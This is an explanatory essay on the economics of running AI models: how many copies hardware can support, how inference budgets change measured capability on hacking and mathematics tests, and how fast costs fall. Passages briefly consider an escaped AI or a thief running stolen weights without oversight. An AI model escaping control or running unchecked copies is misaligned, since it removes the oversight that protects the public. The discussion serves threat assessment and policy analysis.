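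The numbers in the bottom row are probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats each request as new, so the model has to read all 128,000 tokens before it writes anything. An agent usually returns to the same text many times, and can often reuse the stored record instead of rereading the text. The table also assumes that every chip runs the same model. All the numbers would be lower for a larger model, and higher for a smaller one that could do the same work.

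Operators can't devote all these chips to new AI workers, because customers are already using them. Epoch AI estimates that demand could reach 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Meta or Apple do. It expects the world's capacity to produce tokens with a model of this size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year. If so, anyone who wants to run a million more copies will increasingly have to outbid other users for the chips.

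### Fleets that companies run

Some companies have begun to publish how many agents they run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in also used tens of thousands of agents.

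These fleets are large compared with the companies' staffs, but the hardware could support much larger ones. Running 30,000 instances of a model the size of Kimi K2.6, each writing 35 tokens a second, would take eight or nine racks for texts of 25,000 tokens, or about 100 racks for texts of 128,000. Anthropic's models may well be larger and need several times as many racks, but there are tens of thousands of racks in the world.

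Thirty thousand agents are not equivalent to 30,000 workers. If each agent worked around the clock at a person's pace, they would do as much as 90,000 people, but many spend part of their time waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic employees' Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person to respond. However, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If these 30,000 agents made all of them, each made one about every 80 seconds on average, so they can't have been idle for most of the month.

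Another of Anthropic's figures implies far fewer agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Inc. Russia gives the company's staff as more than 3,500. If 3,500 employees each work 40 hours a week, the agents work 840,000 hours a week, which is equivalent to about 5,000 running at any moment. The figure is probably lower because most of the 30,000 agents don't work in interactive sessions with a person.

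Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention, rather than agents' speed, now limits how much agents can produce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. A company that checks its agents' work may therefore run far fewer copies than its chips allow. Someone who stole the model, or an escaped AI, wouldn't have to check anything, so the number of copies a careful company runs is a poor guide to how many others could run.

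### A laboratory, a state and a thief

The number of copies depends on who has the model. The table below compares several owners, assuming that each instance writes 35 tokens a second and that a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million output tokens. The OpenAI rows are based on Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day, and the other rows are based on a model like Kimi K2.6 with texts of 25,000 tokens.

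| Owner | Computing power | Instances at once | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with one server | 8 GB200 or GB300 chips | about 400 | 150 to 1,500 |
| Thief with one rack | 72 GB200 or GB300 chips | about 3,600 | 1,350 to 13,500 |
| OpenAI in 2025, 5% of its computing power | 55,000 H100-equivalents | about 720,000 | 270,000 to 2.7 million |
| OpenAI in 2025, all its inference chips | 480,000 H100-equivalents | about 6 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
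| State with a tenth of the world's GB200s and GB300s | 340,000 chips | about 17 million | 6.5 to 65 million |

A laboratory has to decide how much of its hardware to take away from customers and experiments. The 5% that the Automated Coder test allows would have let OpenAI do the work of at least 270,000 people. If OpenAI had stopped all training and turned away every customer, it could have more than doubled the figure for its inference chips. A company would be unlikely to do this for long, but it might for a few weeks if it thought it was close to a breakthrough.

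A thief is limited by the minimum hardware needed to run a model as well as by budget. The weights of a trillion-parameter model alone fill the memory of nearly three GB200 chips, and the text it processes needs more, so an ordinary computer couldn't run even one copy at a reasonable speed. The estimate for a single server assumes that it produces a ninth of a full rack's tokens, or about 14,000 a second. That is close to what DeepSeek got from each of its servers, but a criminal gang without DeepSeek's engineers would probably do worse. Still, a single server could support 150 competent workers, which would be a large staff for a gang.

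A government that stole or commandeered a model might run more copies of it than the company that trained it. In May 2026 the leading AI companies did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A government with large data centers on its territory could order their owners to run the model.

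## How much does a larger budget change what a model can do?

Chips that could run more copies of a model can instead let one copy work longer on a hard task, or try it a hundred times, and either may turn a failure into a success. So even a capability level meant to describe only what one copy can do depends on a budget. Every test has to stop somewhere, and whoever picks the stopping point decides how much computing to use on each task.

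Suppose a tester stops a model after 2.5 million tokens, before it has finished a task. The model fails the test whether it needed 3 million tokens or could never have done the task. A single-instance definition can leave out cost, but anyone who tests a model against it has to choose a budget.

The same was true of game-playing programs before language models. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, combined a trained network with a search procedure that used the network to look many moves ahead. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) gives its rating as 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s, so the network was about as good as a professional without search and far better than any person with it.

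### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

There are two basic ways to spend more on one task, which researchers call serial and parallel scaling. In serial scaling, the model writes more tokens in a single attempt and uses them to plan, test its work and correct mistakes. In parallel scaling, it starts the task from scratch many times, and the best result is kept.

Repeated sampling and longer reasoning were both familiar ways to use extra inference compute by the end of 2024. That year, Brown and colleagues studied repeated sampling, and Snell and colleagues studied how best to use extra inference compute. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published a chart of its scores on a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent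 is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Models have improved a great deal since then, but making more attempts still raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100, by the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^n. This assumes the attempts are independent, and a success is only useful if somebody can recognize it.

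Repeated attempts often aren't independent, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a model scores 1% on a test of 100 problems. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, it would solve about 63 of them with 100 attempts at each. If it always solves one problem and can never solve the others, it would still solve only one with 100 attempts at each. One attempt per problem isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

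Real models fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems, with a different set-up each time. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved about 11.

Correct answers are easier to recognize in some fields than in others. A programmer can run the code, and a mathematician can use a program that checks proofs, but most medical and legal advice has no similar test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how this changes the effect of a larger budget. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

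Researchers gave six models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, and let them submit up to 999 answers to each. The extra submissions raised the average score by 25 percentage points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain is larger than a user would see in real work, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, while a user would have to choose one.

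### What one success costs

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and reliability in a single figure:

expected cost per success = cost of one attempt / success rate

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, a model needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. At $2 per attempt and a 1% success rate, each success costs an average of $200, while a model with a 0% success rate won't succeed on any budget.

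An unreliable model can therefore be cheaper to use. A success from this one costs $200, compared with $2,000 from a model that always succeeds. However, the formula doesn't include the cost of checking. If an expert who earns $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, every attempt costs another $25. A success then costs $2,700 from the unreliable model and $2,025 from the reliable one.

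Paying more for each token can also lower the cost of a correct answer. Erol and colleagues calculated the expected cost of a correct answer on AIME, a mathematics competition, for somebody who could use either a given model or a human expert. The cost averaged $14.01 a problem with GPT-4o and $2.85 with o1, whose tokens were more expensive. They also tested taking a majority vote over several answers and having a model revise its own work. With the models of 2024 and early 2025, neither method usually improved the results enough to cover its cost.

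ARC Prize publishes a cost per task, so the same calculation is possible for o3. On ARC-AGI-1, o3's two runs cost about $34 per solved puzzle at the lower setting and $5,200 at the higher one. Most of the puzzles solved at the higher setting were already within reach at the lower one, so the $5,200 average understates the cost of the additional puzzles, which was about $38,000 each.

A very small budget can be wasteful too. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests the institute ran with the security company Irregular. On difficult hacking tasks, the cost per success first fell as the budget for each attempt grew, then rose again. A model with a small budget rarely succeeds because it runs out of tokens before it can finish, while much of the extra money in a very large budget goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

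A criminal with thousands of possible targets would want to stop each attempt near the lowest point of that curve, but a government that needs to get into one particular network would keep going well past that point.

### Unsolved mathematics at $300 a problem

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test with an unusually explicit budget. The test has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so a correct answer is easy to recognize. The model gets one attempt at each conjecture and has to stop after $300 or 72 hours of work.

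Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports results for five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models settled none. Astra used its full $300 budget on each of its 66 failures, so the whole test cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

Astra would have scored three if OpenAI had charged less for it. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol to decide when to stop each attempt. At those prices, Astra disproved a third conjecture for a little over $200. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, which put the cost at $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed the result from the score even though the proof was correct.

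They also made attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. These were less systematic but show what happens when the same model tries the same problem again. The table includes the attempts from the main test.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
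| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | No successes |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the main test, and solved five conjectures instead of two. The main test's average of $10,000 per solution describes hardly any of the conjectures. Astra solved No. 74 every time it tried, for around $160, while 56 others remained unsolved. The larger budget mattered most for Nos. 548 and 571, which needed both a limit above $300 and more than one attempt.

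Astra might have solved some of the other conjectures with more attempts, despite the 172 failures. If it had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would still fail 172 times in a row about 18% of the time. With a 3% chance, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time. So a buyer willing to spend $30,000 or more per solution might have found another one or two, but probably not dozens.

The test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. We can't fairly compare the 17 with Astra's two unless we know how much everyone spent and how often they failed. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that announcements of AI proofs often leave out both.

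### Twenty times the tokens

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the most evidence about how budgets affect performance. In its March tests, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt. Models needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, so they would have failed those tasks under a 10-million limit.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, raising the success rate another 25 points, to 55%, would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

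AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect as a change in time horizon, the length of hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon of the most advanced models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

If a threshold applied to any model with an 80% success rate on eight-hour hacking tasks, a model could be well below it at the smaller budget and well above it at the larger one. The larger budget is also modest compared with an expert's fee. In the March tests, an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $800 for an eight-hour task.

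The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Two forecasters who use the same tests with different token limits could therefore expect models to reach the same capability level in different years.

Larger budgets seem to help partly because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and programming tasks, AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, and found that this number rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens.

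AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million for some of its figures because, without it, the newest models succeed so often on the existing tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for researchers comparing models over time, but a company deciding whether a model is dangerous can't assume that attackers will stop at the same limit.

### Where more spending stops helping

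Not all other subjects follow the same pattern. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests normally use with much larger ones and averaged the gains over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
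| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming tests showed small gains partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on programming tasks when the budget starts at 1 million tokens and rises to 10 million.

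On HealthBench, by contrast, giving the models more than 600 times the usual, tiny token budget made almost no difference. The main reason is probably that a model can't find a medical fact it doesn't know by thinking for longer, and it has no program to run that would reveal a mistake. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the way they ran and graded the test may also have contributed.

Models also fail because they stop producing new answers. In the version of the experiment where models learned whether each answer was right, about six in seven failed FrontierMath attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and the rest ended because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, nearly 40% of failures came from running out of tokens, so a larger budget would be more likely to help there.

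When one long attempt gets stuck, several shorter ones may do better. Dividing the same total budget among ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, provided someone could pick out the right answer. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. No single way of spending a budget is always best, so a figure such as "$300 a problem" doesn't fully describe a test.

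A curve that has stopped rising can also mean very different things. On *The Last Ones*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because the attack was too hard for it. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from Anthropic, stopped improving when it was completing most of the attack on average. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens.

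### A curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success as a curve over a wide range of budgets. The low end shows what an attacker with little money could do, and the high end is a better guide to what a government could do. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A tester can cover every budget with one test by giving each task the largest budget and recording how many tokens the model uses to solve it. If the model solves 30 of 100 tasks within 1 million tokens, 45 within 10 million and 50 within 50 million, those are three points on the curve.

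This shortcut isn't perfect, because a model may work differently when it is told that little of its budget is left. In the Erdős test, a display showed Astra its remaining budget but calculated it with the wrong prices. When Astra had really spent $300, the display showed about $140 left. With the correct figure, it might have finished sooner or given up on an unpromising idea.

Evaluators also need to say which tokens they count. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test of open problems that allows four attempts at each problem, with 1 million output tokens per attempt. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is higher, but it also counts everything the model reads. The agents in the RE-Bench experiment read about 58 tokens for every token they wrote. At that rate, they would reach AISI's limit after writing about 42,000 tokens.

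A useful report would therefore give the money spent as well as the tokens used, the number of attempts, and whether the model could find out if an answer was right. The hardest part is knowing when to stop raising the budget, since the large budgets that matter most are also the most expensive to test. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model no longer solves harder tasks, and to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs. If those predictions are unreliable, a developer will have to spend $100,000 on a test to learn what an attack with that budget could achieve.

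### Ord on who can use an expensive capability

Ord argues that inference scaling changes who can use a capability as well as how high a model scores. A company pays once to improve a model through training, and every user gets the better model, but if it improves results by using more inference compute, somebody has to pay again for each task.

When a model needs a larger inference budget, each copy costs more to run and fewer copies can run on the same chips. Ord thinks the first human-level AI systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Policymakers and safety researchers could then study such systems before they had much effect on society.

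Access would also become less equal. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a homeless man drink the same Coke. Ord said AI had been like that for a while, but "I think that era is over". OpenAI was then introducing a subscription at ten times the price.

Inference scaling has a mixed effect on the risk from stolen models. A thief who wants to run a model at scale would still have to pay for the computing, so having the weights is worth less. But someone who needs help with only a few tasks, such as obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, could spend a great deal on each one, so more models would be good enough for the purpose. Ord's first version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), claimed that inference scaling would lower the importance of securing weights. By October he had softened this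 to "somewhat lower".

Ord also sees a problem for laws based on training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times as much inference compute as usual and performs like one trained with 10^27. Only the second model would be above the EU AI Act's threshold. Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon such thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. He suggests that regulators could also rely on tests with large inference budgets.

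The hacking results give Ord's argument only limited support. The larger budget raised a model's horizon substantially, from two hours to 14, but almost anyone who could afford the smaller budget could afford the larger one. His point about inequality matters more for tasks like the Erdős conjectures, where the next success may cost tens of thousands of dollars. It doesn't apply where extra spending has stopped helping.

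Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that models use more compute partly because they now do larger tasks, which isn't the same as needing more for the tasks they did before. A person would also charge more for a week's work than for an hour's. If token use rises only in proportion to the time a person would need, as AISI found, the AI's cost relative to a person's stays about the same as tasks get longer. But the evidence isn't settled, because AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which suggest a steeper rise.

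Epoch AI accepts that new capabilities can be expensive at first but doubts they will stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a capability that costs 100 times too much for most users would become affordable to them in two to three years. That delay may be minor for a business waiting to automate its accounts, but for a dangerous capability it would mean that only governments and the richest companies could use it during those years.

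## How fast does an expensive capability become cheap?

Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. A capability that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in nine years at the slowest rate and in about eight months at the fastest. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "the price of AI".

Suppose this year's best model charges $10 per million tokens, uses a million tokens on a certain kind of task and succeeds half the time. Next year two new models come out. The small one also succeeds half the time, but it needs only 500,000 tokens and charges $2 per million. The large one succeeds 90% of the time, uses 5 million tokens and charges $8 per million. There are then at least four ways to describe what has happened:

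- The lowest price per token for this level of performance has fallen fivefold, from $10 to $2 per million.
- The price of a fixed score, 50%, has fallen tenfold, from $10 an attempt to $1.
- The cost of a completed task, counting failed attempts, has fallen from $20 to $2 with the small model, but has risen to about $44 with the large one.
- The cost of running the best model has risen fourfold, from $10 an attempt to $40.

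### The price of a token

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast token prices had fallen for models that performed equally well. For a given score on one of six tests, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it listed each model that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model. The list for the science questions starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, did better on the same questions at $0.12 per million tokens.

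Epoch AI then fitted a trend to each list. The price of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the tests and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median rose to 200-fold when Epoch AI left out prices from before January 2024.

These trends track the price of getting one score, and getting everything else the older model could do may cost more. Phi 4 sets the final price in nine of the 21 lists. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune models to well-known tests, and a small model tuned this way could match GPT-4's scores without being a good replacement for it.

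Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked at the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. He collected about 21,000 list prices and rated the models on a scale that combines scores from 64 tests. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given rating fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

The difference in method explains only part of the gap. When Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a given rating, much as Epoch AI had, the price fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the rating, and even the larger fall is only 2.3-fold. The rest of the gap may come from the different periods covered, since Epoch AI's prices end in early 2025, or from Zhu's broader scale, on which doing well on one test helps a model less.

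Zhu also found that the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more ability for a similar price, and half of it happened in two months, February and September 2025. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall. A buyer waiting for a capability to become affordable may therefore see no change for months, then a large drop on the day a new model comes out.

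Buyers who want the newest models may not see prices fall. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed almost no trend for flagship models. Du attributes the flagship result to models that reason at length, which cost about 31 times as much per token, on average, as models that don't.

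### The price of a fixed score

A fall in token prices doesn't help much if newer models use many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a test. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted an equation of this form:

log(cost of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time

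The coefficient c measures how cost changes over time for models with the same score. The score is transformed, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The main results include only models that improved on earlier ones in score or cost.

The cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics competition, which the paper summarizes as 5- to 10-fold. On a programming test it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a modest rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

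Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower than Epoch AI's because they count tokens, cover a later period, and have almost ten times as many models per test. Epoch AI had checked whether counting tokens would change its results and found that costs and token prices fell at broadly similar rates. In the largest discrepancy, one fell 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold. But Epoch AI had excluded reasoning models, which use the most tokens, so its check doesn't settle whether counting tokens changes the results.

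Newer models can also use fewer tokens to get the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, reports that o4-mini scored about 27% on a mathematics test in April 2025 using 43 million tokens. Eight months later GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, got the same score with 5 million. Even if each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost three times as much as o4-mini's, getting that score would have cost about a third as much as before.

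Costs seem to fall fastest for the newest abilities. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Lifland had suggested in the AI 2027 forecast that an ability's price is practically infinite at first, since no amount of computing would have let GPT-2 do what a 2025 model can do. The price then drops steeply once the ability is possible and eventually levels off near physical limits, on his account. An average over all abilities may therefore underestimate how quickly a new one gets cheaper in its first year or two, although new abilities also have the shortest price histories.

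### What a thief gains by waiting

How soon a stolen copy of B becomes cheap to run depends on why prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, which they define broadly to include better training data and more efficient model designs. They assume hardware costs fall by about 30% a year and attribute the rest of the price decline to competition between sellers.

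A thief who stole B's weights would benefit from cheaper hardware, but not from the many other improvements that require training a new model. With cheaper hardware alone, the cost of running B would take almost six years to fall from $2,000 an hour to the $260 an hour that an engineer costs. Better software for running models would shorten this, and a skilled thief could use B to train a smaller model. Still, a rival company will often sell B's abilities cheaply long before the stolen copy is cheap to run. The theft is most dangerous before that happens, when a thief willing to pay B's high running costs has abilities that few others can get.

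### The cost of a finished task

A fixed test score is only a stand-in for finished work. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. A 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman found the same rate of decline since 2023 in the cost of completing tasks, allowing for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

Zhu also tried to measure the cost of a completed task, and couldn't establish that it had fallen. But he had only one count of the tokens each model used, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest costs. Zhu says he can't use his figures to test theirs. So 13-fold is the most relevant estimate for a cost clause, but it still needs an independent check.

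Long tasks may not get cheaper as fast as short ones. A better model can answer a science question in fewer tokens because it already knows the answer, but it still has to write all the code for a large program. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more of the training used for reasoning models doesn't seem to fit more steps into each token. For such tasks, most of the savings would have to come from cheaper tokens rather than fewer tokens.

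### The cost of the best model

While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold each year, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once. In their example, the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

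The share of progress that came from higher spending varied by test. On the science questions, about half of the improvement coincided with higher costs, and the best score available on a small budget had stopped rising. Budgets mattered much less in mathematics and programming. On the mathematics competition, models that cost $0.10 to test performed about as well as $1 models had three months earlier. The estimate for record-holders is rough because only five to seven data points on each test set a record.

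If the trend holds, each new capability will start at a higher price and take longer to become affordable, even if prices keep falling at the same rate. Suppose a task costs $10,000 when an AI first does it, and most users can afford $100. If prices fall 10-fold each year, those users wait two years. If the next capability starts at three times the price, they wait two and a half years, and at 18 times the price, more than three.

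### From $10,000 to $100

The general formula for the delay is:

years until affordable = log(starting cost / affordable cost) / log(yearly fall)

The table gives the delay in months at four rates of decline. The last two rows apply to the first model that can match B's abilities at the lower price.

| Fall in cost | 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
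| $10,000 to $100 a task | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| B's $2,000 an hour to an engineer's $260 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| B's $2,000 an hour to A's $2 | 52 | 36 | 32 | 21 |

The 50-fold column is now hard to defend as a forecast. It is based on token prices up to early 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, and both later estimates, which track the cost of reaching a score or completing a task, show much slower declines. A 100-fold fall in two to three years is more realistic, though Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the highest scores would shorten that to about 16 months. Zhu's estimate of a 40% fall per year, which gives the nine-year figure, is probably too slow for this purpose because it doesn't count savings from using fewer tokens.

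If a company finds that its AI can carry out a dangerous attack for $10,000, other companies and governments have perhaps two years to prepare before the same attack costs $100. But the company may not publish the result, and someone may have had the capability before the first public demonstration.

### What a cost clause did to the AI 2027 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of the superhuman coder shows how assumptions about price become assumptions about dates. Near the end of their list of milestones, an AI that already codes as cheaply and quickly as a person has to reach 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. In April 2025 the forecasters gave these estimates for that step:

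| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 months | 1 month to 4 years |
| Jurkovic | 6 months | 1 month to 3 years |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 13.5 months | 4.5 months to 3 years |

A definition with no requirement for cost or speed would therefore have brought the forecast date forward by roughly six months to a year.

Lifland started from a 30-fold fall in cost, which would take about 18 months if costs fell 10-fold a year and about four months if they fell 10,000-fold a year. The steepest trend he cited, about 1,000-fold a year, came from RE-Bench, where within four months one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched its predecessor at about a tenth of the cost. He suspected this improvement was unusually large, but he also expected later agents to use computing more efficiently, and he widened his range to allow for other uncertainties.

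The model uses a distribution whose median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, so the range determines the median. For Lifland, that is √(1 × 48), or 6.9 months. If he had used FutureSearch's lower bound of 4.5 months and kept his own upper bound, his median would have been 14.7 months, slightly longer than FutureSearch's. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how fast the step could go.

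Schwarz, who explained FutureSearch's reasoning in a separate post, thought token prices were more likely to fall 10-fold a year than to keep falling 50-fold. FutureSearch allowed about 39 months more than the other forecasters across four parts of the forecast, but only 7 of those months came from the step for cost and speed. The largest share, 14 months, came from teaching AI to work without ready-made tests of whether its code is right.

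In December 2025 Lifland added a correction saying he had treated an improvement that makes an agent faster as if it also let the company run more agents. If a new model needs a thirtieth as many tokens for each task, it finishes the task in a thirtieth of the time and at a thirtieth of the cost, but each running copy takes up as much hardware as before. The company therefore has the speed it needs, but still has to find a way to run 30 times as many copies.

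Lifland redid the calculation with a target of 27,000, which is 30 for the number of copies multiplied by 30² for speed. He squared the speed factor because he counts doubling the speed as equivalent to quadrupling the number of copies. This gave him 0.7 years using the RE-Bench trend and 1.9 years using Epoch AI's token prices.

Later evidence on prices favors FutureSearch's assumption over a 50-fold yearly fall, and a slower fall makes the step longer. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 engineers, a finished task had to become 900 times cheaper than a person's work. FutureSearch thought a 900-fold fall was too much to require, because an AI might start out costing as much per hour as a person but working five times as fast. That would leave a 180-fold fall, which takes about 16 months at 50-fold a year and two years at 13-fold. These figures assume that AI research continues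 at its 2024 pace, whereas the full forecast accounts for AI speeding it up.

They also assume that the AI initially costs about as much as a person. Jurkovic guessed that the first AI with the necessary skills would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper just to undercut an engineer, but thought it might instead be cheap from the start because developers try to keep running costs low. In METR's tests in early 2025, AI was already about five times as fast as people and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore allowed only four months for the same step in their simpler forecasting method, which extends the trend in those tests.

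## How much more work do extra copies and faster copies get done?

Model A's 31,000 human-equivalent workers and model B's 31 come from multiplication, on the assumption that a thousand copies are a thousand times as useful as one. That assumption is reasonable when a job splits into separate pieces, such as searching thousands of contracts for flaws. It is much less reasonable for a research project or a large program, where workers need each other's results.

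### A thousand copies, 32 workers' output

A common way to describe this is:

output = s × L^λ

L is the number of workers, s is each worker's speed, and λ (lambda), which is between 0 and 1, describes how well the job divides among them. If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workers raises output by only 41%, and doubling output takes four times as many workers.

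The table gives the output of a group, with one worker's output as 1.

| Workers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 11 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 32 | 8 |
| 31,000 | 31,000 | about 1,400 | 176 | 22 |

At λ = 0.5, A's owner has a thousand times as many workers as B's owner but gets 32 times as much done.

Returns diminish partly because the first workers take the most promising ideas. Two workers may also pursue the same idea without knowing it, and everybody spends time finding out what the others have done. λ therefore depends on the job. It is close to 1 for telephoning voters and close to 0 for a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

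Estimates of λ from human teams may not carry over to AI. Copies of a model all have the same knowledge, whereas a second engineer usually knows things the first doesn't, which suggests a lower λ for copies. But copies can read each other's complete notes in seconds and don't compete for promotion, which suggests a higher λ.

### The part that stays slow

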